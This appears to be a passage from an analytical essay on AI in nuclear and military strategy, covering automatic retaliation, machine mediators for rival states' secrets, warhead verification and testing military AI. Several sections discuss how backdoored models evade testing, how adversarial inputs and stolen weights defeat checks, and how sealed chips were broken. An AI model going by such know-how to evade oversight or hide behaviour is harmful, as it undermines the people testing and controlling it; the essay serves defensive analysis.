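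Such a system has an advantage over people deciding in haste. Leaders who know their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter also waited for explosions, which are much harder to fake than a satellite signal. If a similar system had controlled the Soviet response in September 1983, sunlight on the clouds would not have triggered it. Petrov's judgement was valuable because the Soviet Union might have responded to a warning before anything had exploded.

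Automatic retaliation adds little to deterrence. If an enemy believes that officers would carry out their orders nine times in ten, replacing the officers with a machine raises the chance of retaliation from 90% to 100%. Almost any government that would be deterred by the certainty of losing its cities would also be deterred by a 90% chance. Officers can also prevent a catastrophe if the sensors are wrong or someone has tampered with them. The case for automation is stronger for a state that fears an attack would kill or cut off all its officers, but extra bunkers and radio links can remove much of that risk.

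Gartzke and Lindsay recall the joke in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows about it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter, its system for launching nuclear retaliation, secret. The American public learned of it only in the 1990s, so it could have done little to deter Washington. An automatic system that a rival had secretly disabled would be worse still, because its owners would feel safe while the rival knew they were not.

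### Third parties and the excuse "we were hacked"

A government or armed group that wants two other states to fight could plant evidence that one has attacked the other. It may be able to do this without hacking their systems. Leys imagines Hamas placing a targeting radar on the roof of a school, so that an Israeli Harpy detects a threat and attacks the building. A third party could set a similar trap on a disputed border.

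A hacker who wants something has to make a demand, which often helps investigators identify him, but a hacker who wants two other states to fight can stay silent. Malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018 contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers exposed the clues as false within weeks, and the United States later charged Russian intelligence officers. A government that has just received a missile warning would have far less time to investigate.

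Still, a third party would need enough access to stage a convincing attack and good reason to expect that the victim would blame the intended state. Few can break into a nuclear warning system, and those that can would probably suffer from the war too. An attack on a border robot is easier to arrange, but it leaves governments more time to investigate before they escalate.

Uncertainty about who is to blame can also help avoid war. A government whose weapon has killed foreign soldiers can blame a hack or a glitch, and the other government can accept this explanation without looking weak. Leys describes a similar way out of the June 2019 crisis, when Iran shot down an American drone and President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had done it by mistake. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan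 protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate.

The more often states falsely blame an attack on a software malfunction, the less useful that excuse becomes. Any state could try a small attack and blame the software if other governments always believed the excuse, but governments that never believed it would mistake every real malfunction for aggression.

A state that blames an accident on a machine may also be less likely to be forgiven than one that blames a person. An article in Just Security refers to research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown, than after an error by an AI-directed system. The experts apparently wanted to punish the rival for having delegated a lethal decision at all. The article does not give the number of experts or the size of the difference, so the finding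 needs caution. Experts answering a hypothetical question also have less reason to restrain their anger than leaders who would have to fight the war. Because adversaries may forgive machines less, Deeks recommends in her brief for Erskine's collection against replacing people with machines that are not more accurate.

Before an autonomous weapon fires in self-defence, Leys wants it to transmit a record of what it detected. He calls this the "orange box" rule, after the flight recorders in aircraft. Without it, a weapon like the Harpy, which crashes into its target, would destroy the evidence. The record would help an honest government find out what happened, but it might not convince the victim, who would receive it from the state that owned the weapon. An intruder skilled enough to make the weapon fire might also have altered the record.

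### Self-defence against a machine's apparent attack

International law generally allows a state to use force without the UN Security Council's permission only in self-defence. Many lawyers think this includes striking just before an enemy does, if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Leys asks what happens to this rule when the apparent attacker is a machine.

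He finds it unclear whether a machine that fires without a direct order has carried out an "armed attack", which the UN Charter requires before a state may defend itself. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but that supplying those bands with weapons is not. If an autonomous weapon counts only as a weapon, the state it fires on might have no right to defend itself.

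This reading is strained because the court was considering weapons that a state gives to rebels, who then decide how to use them. A state that sends its own robot across a border has not handed that decision to anyone else. Leys expects scepticism and suggests a compromise, in which courts treat a small attack by a machine like a border skirmish. The owner would be responsible for the damage, but the victim would have no right to start a war over it.

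Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes. Leys argues that a state cannot claim self-defence if no attack was coming, however reasonable its error. Deeks would excuse a mistake that was both honest and objectively reasonable, even if another state had poisoned the data. Her rule gives governments a reason to protect their systems, because a state that neglected its cyber security would struggle to show that the resulting mistake was reasonable. Leys's rule is easier to apply to a machine, because a court would not have to work out what the machine "believed".

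The United States claimed self-defence after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Leys says that the crew acted on the computer's reports, while Kahn and colleagues hold that the crew acted against them. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the disaster partly to earlier decisions about software by procurement officials and contractors. These accounts are compatible if the computer held the right information but presented it badly. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Leys favours a similar approach to machines' mistakes, in which the owner pays compensation without accepting moral blame.

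He also proposes rules that would give machines fewer chances to start a war. In a crisis, a swarm of drones would have to take the first hit before firing back, unless people were in danger. A swarm can lose 5 or 10% of its drones and keep working, and nobody has to avenge them. This is his best proposal, because it uses the main advantage of uncrewed weapons to gain time. But a rival who knew the rule could destroy a few drones every week at little risk, and the drones would still have to judge correctly whether people were in danger.

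Another of Leys's rules deals with wars that have ended. A submarine that has lost contact with its commanders may not receive news of a ceasefire, so he would have it stop hunting after, say, 72 hours without confirmation that the war continues. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the submarine's radio for three days. Leys accepts that risk because wrongly holding fire does less harm to peace than sinking a ship after the ceasefire.

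### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes this agreement as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. It also reports that sixty countries have endorsed a broader American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. An early version of that declaration contained a pledge on nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

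None of these promises is a treaty, and Russia joined neither of the two nuclear pledges. The agreement between the American and Chinese leaders covers only the decision itself. A president who launches missiles because software has misread a satellite picture has still made that decision personally, so the agreement would not prevent the kind of error that Petrov faced. The 2022 pledge is better on this point because it also covers the information behind the decision, but it does not define how much a person has to check.

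Other states also cannot easily check whether a government is keeping its promises. Satellite images can show how many missile silos it has, but not whether an officer or a program passes on the order to launch.

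## Machines that handle secrets between rival states

A government won't open its command posts and warheads to a rival to prove that it is keeping a promise about its nuclear weapons, because the rival would learn how to defeat the weapons. Some researchers hope that a machine could examine such secrets and report only an agreed conclusion. Two states that distrust each other would then delegate a decision that depends on sensitive information to the same machine.

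### Why rivals fail to make a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should usually prefer a settlement that gives each side what it would have won. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is private information. A state knows more about its own strength than its rival does, but its rival has little reason to believe what it says, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. Another is that a state may be unable to make a reliable promise. A rising power may sincerely promise to leave its neighbour alone, but nothing holds it to that promise once it is stronger. Fearon also considered prizes that cannot be divided, such as a holy site, but thought they seldom explain a war because states can usually offer something else in exchange.

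Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. A has a secret weapon and knows it would win with probability 0.8. War is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A, so A will not settle for less. B does not know about the weapon and puts A's chance at 0.5. War seems worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to B, so B will concede at most 60. No deal satisfies both, so they fight.

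If B knew the true probability, it would value war at only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 and concede up to 90. Both states would then prefer any settlement that gave A between 70 and 90 to war. But, as with a hidden intrusion, A cannot show B the weapon without helping B counter it.

### Machines that could forget

Allan Dafoe and colleagues discuss several ways around this problem in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). One is "structured transparency", in which the owner of some information lets others use it for a narrow purpose but otherwise keeps it private. They also suggest that an AI could act as a trustworthy mediator. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out that a machine mediator could be credibly committed to erasing what it learned, whereas people and organisations cannot reliably forget a secret and may leak it later.

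*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal. It starts with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. In its solution, they agree on a model, the wording of the question, the form of the inputs (whole numbers up to a certain size) and the two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each then enters their wealth, and the model outputs one of the two answers.

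To handle secrets between rival states, a model must retain nothing from one use to the next, and information must flow only along routes that the users have agreed on and can check. The model must also be competent and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. Its users would X-ray the chip, compare the image with the blueprints, put the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off the power to clear its memory.

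Cryptographers can already solve the millionaires' puzzle without a trusted machine. In secure multi-party computation, the parties exchange scrambled messages that let them calculate the agreed result without learning one another's inputs. Mathematical proofs support the method, but it becomes impractical for large, loosely defined tasks such as predicting who would win a war. Shumailov and colleagues want to use trained models for such tasks. They admit that this gives weaker guarantees, partly because human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model did what its users meant.

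Shumailov and colleagues also say that current technology only partly meets their requirements. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. But they say the versions on Nvidia's H100 and H200, chips widely used for large models, do not keep data in memory confidential or ensure that nothing remains after use, so the operator has to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again.

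*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes extra components for such sealed areas, to protect sensitive inputs and let several parties verify a computation. It lists six requirements, including accuracy, confidentiality and low cost, and claims that only its design meets them all. Even if that is right, a rival's intelligence service is much harder to defend against than an ordinary dishonest user. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the sealed areas of Intel and AMD processors, in an attack they called TEE.fail. They needed physical access to the computer, which the state housing it would have.

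### How much suspicion a deal can survive

Suppose that A and B let a machine read both sides' war plans, and it reports that A would win with probability 0.8. B thinks there is a probability q that someone has doctored the report, in which case it would go back to its own estimate of 0.5. B's new estimate is

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.8 − 0.3q,

so it will concede at most 90 − 30q. A still needs 70. A deal is therefore possible as long as q is no more than two thirds.

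This is encouraging, because B can think the report is probably false and still prefer to settle. But suspicion reduces what A can get. If q is one third, B will concede at most 80 instead of 90.

The two-thirds limit depends heavily on the other numbers. B might assume that only a weak state would doctor the report, and put A's chance at 0.3 if A did. B would then concede at most 90 − 50q, and the deal would fail once q exceeded 40%. The cost of war matters even more. If war cost each state only 2, A would need 78 and B would concede at most 82 − 30q, so the deal would fail once q exceeded about 13%. The machine has to be most trustworthy when leaders think war would cost little, for instance because they expect uncrewed weapons to do most of the fighting.

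A could also mislead B without tampering with the machine. If A gives the machine forged test results for a weapon that does not work, the machine will report a wrong probability even if it works as designed. Keeping A's documents secret makes this worse, because B's experts cannot check them for signs of forgery. The machine would have to examine the weapon itself to rule out forgery.

### Proving that a warhead is real

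A state that has agreed to scrap warheads could hand over fakes and hide the real ones. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades, but according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of revealing designs has kept checks on the warheads themselves out of practical use for more than fifty years.

Past treaties mostly avoided the problem because inspectors did not need to learn what was inside a warhead. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's declared weapons with satellites and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. The strongest of these systems has had no known major failure. This record shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but not that they would rely on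 a machine that reads secrets.

An information barrier would let inspectors check the contents without seeing the measurements. Britain and Norway began to develop one together in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had collaborated on such research. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes their device, which measures gamma radiation from plutonium and calculates the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. It reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, a sign that the plutonium is suitable for weapons. The device hides the exact ratio because the host state may consider it secret.

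The engineers tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. They then improved its calculations and tested it on standard samples in 2014. Norway and the United Kingdom say that it works in a laboratory, but the challenge now is interpreting its answers about unknown objects in the field.

A host could also pass the test with plutonium that was never part of a warhead, because a "pass" shows only that the container holds the right kind of plutonium. Other researchers therefore propose comparing each object with a warhead known to be real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could find one by visiting a randomly chosen launch site without warning and picking a warhead from a missile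 on active duty. That warhead would probably be real, because a state would be unwise to put fakes on the missiles that defend it.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors ask enough questions. If the ratio could have any of 1,024 values, an inspector allowed to choose a new threshold after each answer could halve the possibilities every time and learn the value after ten questions. The two states therefore have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the device. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring a method's privacy by how much an inspector learns from it, given what the inspector already knew.

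### Who builds the device and who holds it last

The host has to check an information barrier built by the inspectors for a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors have to check one built by the host for a rigged answer.

When one side checks the other's equipment, it also gets a chance to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this problem under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment to be used, with an inspector present. It also stored the equipment between inspections. Devices that measure warheads would be more complicated, so they would have more places to hide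 a change.

Britain and Norway tried to avoid this problem by designing their device together, so that neither had to accept a finished box from the other. According to the UK government, they began with cobalt-60, a radioactive material not used in the core of a bomb, so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely. They took two prototypes to a mock dismantlement exercise in Norway in June 2009 (UK government, 2010).

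Both sides can have confidence in a blueprint they designed together, but the host could still build a unit that differs from it. A common remedy is to make several identical units and let the inspectors choose among them at random. The British and Norwegian device suits this approach because it is modular, fairly cheap and made from standard parts.

Suppose the host supplies ten units. The inspectors draw one for the measurement and take five of the others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 50% chance that they take it home. Rigging a second unit does not help. The chance that the inspectors use one rigged unit and leave the other behind is

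2/10 × 4/9 ≈ 9%.

The host therefore runs a high risk of being caught for a small chance of success, provided the inspectors can recognise a rigged unit when they dismantle it.

The inspectors can't take home the unit that measured the warhead, because it might contain secrets. The host could alter that unit after the draw, so both sides have to seal it or watch it until the measurement is over. Dismantling the unused units may not be enough to rule out tampering. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can yet completely inspect a modern digital chip, whose parts are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

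It proposes a barrier made of simpler analogue electronics. The host also places uranium foils in the neutron beam, so the instrument measures foil and warhead together. If the host uses the same foil for a known warhead and for the object under inspection, matching measurements suggest that the objects match, but inspectors cannot work out what either contains. In the experiment, the method accepted genuine objects made of highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium.

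A host can also make a working device give a false reading by controlling the room around it. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played the fictional nuclear state of Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania. The hosts would not share the building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts might spoof the radiation measurement, and they never settled on an inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier, but that only clear, agreed procedures protect against a change in either side's behaviour.

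### Whether a machine removes the need for trust

Shumailov and colleagues describe a machine that is meant to answer honestly and then forget everything. They say that rivals using it would still have to trust the model's abilities and constraints, but not a mediator's honesty. In Baier's terms, the rivals would replace trust with reliance.

The proposal by Shumailov and colleagues assumes that the system is isolated, that nobody can tamper with its controls, and that someone has already checked the model for known weaknesses and backdoors. Between rival states, intelligence services would target each of these protections. It is also unsettled who should run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral party that all the users trust to be fair, so the users still need a trustworthy mediator, although one with fewer chances to betray them.

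Watching a machine delete a secret doesn't prove that the secret is gone, because the machine may have left a copy elsewhere in its memory or already transmitted it. The safest solution is to use the machine once and then destroy it in front of both sides, which costs little compared with a war. But this also destroys the evidence that B would need if it later suspected a doctored report. The states could keep an encrypted record that opens only with a key from each of them, but A's secret would then still exist, and B's spies would know where to look for it.

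Both states also have reason to hack the machine. A wants it to overstate A's strength, while B wants to read A's plans. If the states use a public model so that both can inspect it, each can also prepare adversarial examples on its own copy, as Shumailov and colleagues warn. A could rewrite its war plan thousands of times at home until the model rated a weak army as a strong one. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then the states couldn't check it.

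Using several models from different makers would make A's deception harder, but each extra model that reads the secrets could also leak them.

A breach of the machine may also expose more than a human envoy could. Suppose an envoy reads 50 documents and has a 10% chance of revealing them all, while a machine reads 50,000 and has a 1% chance. The machine is ten times less likely to leak, but the expected number of exposed documents is 500 for the machine and 5 for the envoy. These figures are invented, but users will be tempted to give a machine far more documents than an envoy, because its main advantage is how much it can read.

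The best reply is that human mediators have serious faults too. A rival can bribe or blackmail an envoy, and neither government can erase his memory afterwards. In the bargaining example, B can also benefit from a report without being sure of it. States can start with questions where a breach would do little harm. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

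These replies justify using machines mostly for narrow questions. The foils in the neutron experiment avoid the problem of erasure because the instrument never records the warhead's signature. This is possible when inspectors only want to know whether two objects match. A machine that predicts the outcome of a war needs the war plans as input, so its users have to hope that the plans are erased afterward.

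### Promises that a machine carries out

Machines might also help with Fearon's other problem, promises that nobody can rely on. Hammond and colleagues cite the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. Russia could not make a binding promise not to use its future strength. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that states could delegate such commitments, including conditional ones, to machines. For example, two rivals might each be willing to disarm only if the other does. A machine could disable both sides' weapons at the same time, so neither would have to go first.

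The same power makes threats more credible. Hammond and colleagues warn that a state could use a machine to commit itself to carrying out a threat unless a rival meets complicated demands. Such a commitment may be credible only if no human can stop it, which gives states a reason to remove people from the decision, as with automatic nuclear retaliation. No one could then stop the machine from carrying out a threat by mistake.

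In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a modern version of the German fear. Other countries might come to believe that the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to overwhelm them, and attack before then. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily bring such an advantage, but ask how Washington could show that it would not abuse one. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill proves little, because an aggressive government would gain even more from being left alone and would gladly pay too. Promises by current leaders are also weak evidence, since leaders are replaced and gaining power may change how they act.

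They therefore consider some speculative mechanisms that would bind the United States more tightly. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that work only after they detect an enemy attack. Or it could install a system that cuts the power to its own military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike.

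All of these are worth hacking. The United States could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A rival could also fake an American first strike to shut down the data centres. Patell and Guest add that each side has an incentive to propose criteria that it secretly knows how to fool. They think it would be easier to agree on a weapon that stops working outside a certain area, because it only has to determine its location. But even that is not simple when the owner has a motive to spoof the weapon's position.

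A penalty also has to be large enough. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, it works only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose the gain is 100, and the state thinks it has a 90% chance of disabling the machine that imposes the penalty. The penalty then has to be at least

100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000.

A state with the most powerful AI would probably be good at disabling such machines. It could also build new weapons without the restrictions, and a rival would find it very hard to verify that it had not.

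Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a penalty can return automatically and still depend on governments to enforce it.

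Partial reassurance may still be enough. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States overwhelmed it, and 20 if it attacked first to prevent this. Attacking first makes sense only if the rival thinks the chance of being overwhelmed is above 20%. If it puts the chance at 30%, measures that lower its estimate to 15% would remove its reason to attack, even if it still thought the United States could cheat.

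## Testing, inspection and other grounds for trust

Rivals can accept partial reassurance if it makes war less attractive than peace. Before switching on its own machine, an army also has to decide how much evidence is enough to trust it, knowing that a capable state may be trying to subvert the machine. Engineers call such evidence assurance, and it can come from testing, inspection or proof.

The Pentagon has long rated new technology on nine readiness levels, from a basic principle to a system proven in the field. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale is misleading for AI. A model can reach level 7, a working prototype in field conditions, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want the military to ask for "justified confidence", meaning evidence that a system will work reliably at a level of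 risk someone has agreed to accept. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in software that gives advice but not in software that controls a weapon.

Browne and Bailey accept that complete confidence is impossible. Their standard works better against accidents than against sabotage. For example, they suggest that a system could pass the check for staying within its orders if extensive testing finds no violation. A system with a backdoor would also pass, unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

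### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose an army tests a target-recognition system 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

An army might test a system 300 times without a failure. If the system's true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing every trial, and a higher failure rate would make that even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that the trials support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

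The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the army draws them at random from the conditions in which it will use the system. Three hundred flights over the same desert range in one sunny week satisfy neither assumption. They give little evidence of how the system would perform in snow, and their results are not independent, because a system that can recognise a truck on Monday will probably recognise the same truck on Tuesday.

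An adversary breaks the second assumption on purpose. A system might fail only when a truck carries one particular roof pattern out of a million possible ones. If each trial uses a random pattern, 300 trials have a 0.03% chance of including the one that causes failure. The army would correctly conclude that the system rarely fails on random patterns. But an enemy who knew the bad pattern could paint it on every truck and make the system fail every time.

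This could explain how the Pentagon's own tests might miss a malicious change to Claude, a point on which Judge Lin found the government's case lacking. But the tests could also miss one in any other supplier's model.

Updates cause another problem, because a clean test record applies only to the version the army tested. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that armies buy platforms over decades while the software on them has to change within days or hours. If a test range can run 50 independent trials a day, 300 trials take six days, so each version of a model that changes weekly will spend six of its seven days in testing. Developers can rerun old trials quickly on a simulator, but once they have adjusted the model to pass those trials, the trials are no longer a random sample.

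### Attack exercises

An army can hire an independent team to look for the worst cases rather than drawing cases at random. In this exercise, often called red-teaming, the team tries to make the system fail by any means a rival might use. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but if the team fails, the system may still have weaknesses that the team did not find with the time and access it had.

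Testers can break into a weapon system with little effort. In its 2018 review of weapon systems, GAO described a team of two who got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Finding weaknesses also doesn't guarantee that they will be fixed. According to another test report cited by GAO, a programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment.

If two teams search a system for flaws separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it finds about half of all flaws, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

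The estimate is usually too low, because some flaws are harder to find than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones. A backdoor that an intelligence service has tested against published detectors would be among the hardest to find. The team's access to the model also limits the exercise. A rival may have stolen the model's weights, so a team that can only type questions into the finished product is imitating a weaker enemy than the army may face.

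### Proofs, records and signatures

A mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Take the simple 1,000-input model described earlier, which gave a truck a score of 5 and needed only a score above zero to mark it. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.004, he can move the total by at most

1,000 × 0.004 = 4,

so the score cannot fall below 1. No attack of that size can hide this truck, however clever it is. The proof says nothing about an attacker who throws a tarpaulin over the truck, because that changes many inputs by far more than 0.004.

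Researchers can prove similar things about real image models, but it is much harder. Nobody can prove that a model will always recognise a hospital, since that would require a mathematical definition of what a hospital looks like.

Proof works better for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. Researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has under 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later paid engineers to put seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Testers who started with control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer could not break out into the rest.

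Such a proof depends on its assumptions. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that let programs read memory they should not be able to reach. A proof about software cannot rule this out if it assumes that the chip behaves properly. The specification may also be incomplete, in which case a system could meet it and still be easy to hack. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons and related systems, notes that much software is insecure because its specification left out security.

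Records of origin list who supplied each piece of data and code and who has changed it since. They are most useful after something has gone wrong. In December 2021, when a serious flaw turned up in Log4j, a free component of thousands of products, many organisations had to search their systems for the component because they had no list of where they used it. If an army learns that a labelling contractor was working for a rival, it can use good records to identify which models to retrain.

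An accurate record of where something came from does not rule out deception. The malicious SolarWinds update came from the real company and carried a genuine signature. Similarly, if a rival paints its trucks misleadingly for a parade, a photograph of them can mislead even though the record of when and where it was taken is correct.

Finally, a cryptographic check can confirm that the approved version of the model is running. A computer calculates a short fingerprint from the model's weights, and changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint. A protected chip then signs a statement giving the fingerprint of the model it has loaded. This would reveal that an intruder had swapped the model after testing, unless he had also extracted the chip's signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did. But the check cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the version the army approved.

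An army can combine these methods so that an attacker has to defeat several of them. For example, the fingerprint ties the running model to the version that the testers examined, and the attack team can use the records to decide which suppliers to suspect. The army still has to trust the people who wrote the specification, made the chip and ran the tests. Sofia and colleagues note that many of the tools come from civilian industries such as car-making and still need testing under hostile conditions. They propose to start with adversarial tests in 2026 and 2027 and finish with trials under realistic operational conditions by 2030. fortiss hopes to do some of this work, so it has an interest in the plan, but the schedule suggests that the tools are not yet ready for military use.

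### Rules that mention hacking

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must also protect the weapons against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

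This wording calls for the right kind of test, since it mentions an enemy who adapts. But the test's value depends on who decides what counts as realistic, and GAO found in 2018 that programme officials dismissed some successful attacks on their systems as unrealistic. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review required for some autonomous weapons. And because the directive is about weapons, it probably does not cover software such as Maven, which only proposes targets.

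Congress has since gone further with the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. The act also calls for security standards that the Pentagon can write into contracts with AI suppliers, and for a team to assess the department's models, with a common assessment method due in June 2027. Unlike the directive, these provisions apply to chatbots and decision-support software. But they mostly order the Pentagon to write its own rules, so the Pentagon will largely decide how strict those rules are.

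The international rules are weaker. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and ban blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, *Final report*, 2019). Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not binding, and a state could comply by considering the problem and doing nothing. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, notes that the 2019 list added only one paragraph to a 2018 draft, so the wording on hacking dates from 2018 or earlier.

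A group of government experts then spent three years on possible elements of a new agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations, to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, and to reduce automation bias. It has no clause on hacking or spoofing, but it would prohibit using a weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A lawyer could argue that this rules out a weapon its owner knows to be easy to hack, but a state that had not looked for weaknesses could say that it did not know of any.

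The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, it also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. If that view prevails, a future agreement will give rivals no way to inspect the software it regulates.

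The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one state can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, but no international rule specifically requires a state to test them against an attacker.

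### Who does the testing

In the United States, the developer and then the armed services each run their own trials to carry out the testing that these rules require. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees trials of major weapons under combat-like conditions and reports its findings to Congress.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The claim of duplication has some merit, because the services have their own test agencies, which know the weapons better. But those agencies belong to the service that wants the weapon, and the office is useful largely because it can tell Congress that a test was too easy.

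The cuts left the office's legal duties in place. A major weapon still cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing. That rule generally does not cover commercial chatbots or new versions of targeting models, which change fastest. The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy that it wanted to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That would give an attack team very little time to examine a large model, and the next one might arrive before the team had finished.

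Some testing capacity remains. Browne and Bailey mention that the Pentagon is investing in shared infrastructure for testing AI, and simulators can run thousands of trials overnight. Simulators can supply many ordinary cases, but they help less with attacks, because someone first has to think of the attack and add it to the simulation, and people with those skills can usually earn more at an AI company.

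### What to do without full assurance

If no combination of methods can guarantee that a system is safe from a capable rival, a state can forbid or limit the delegation of some decisions, or use the system anyway.

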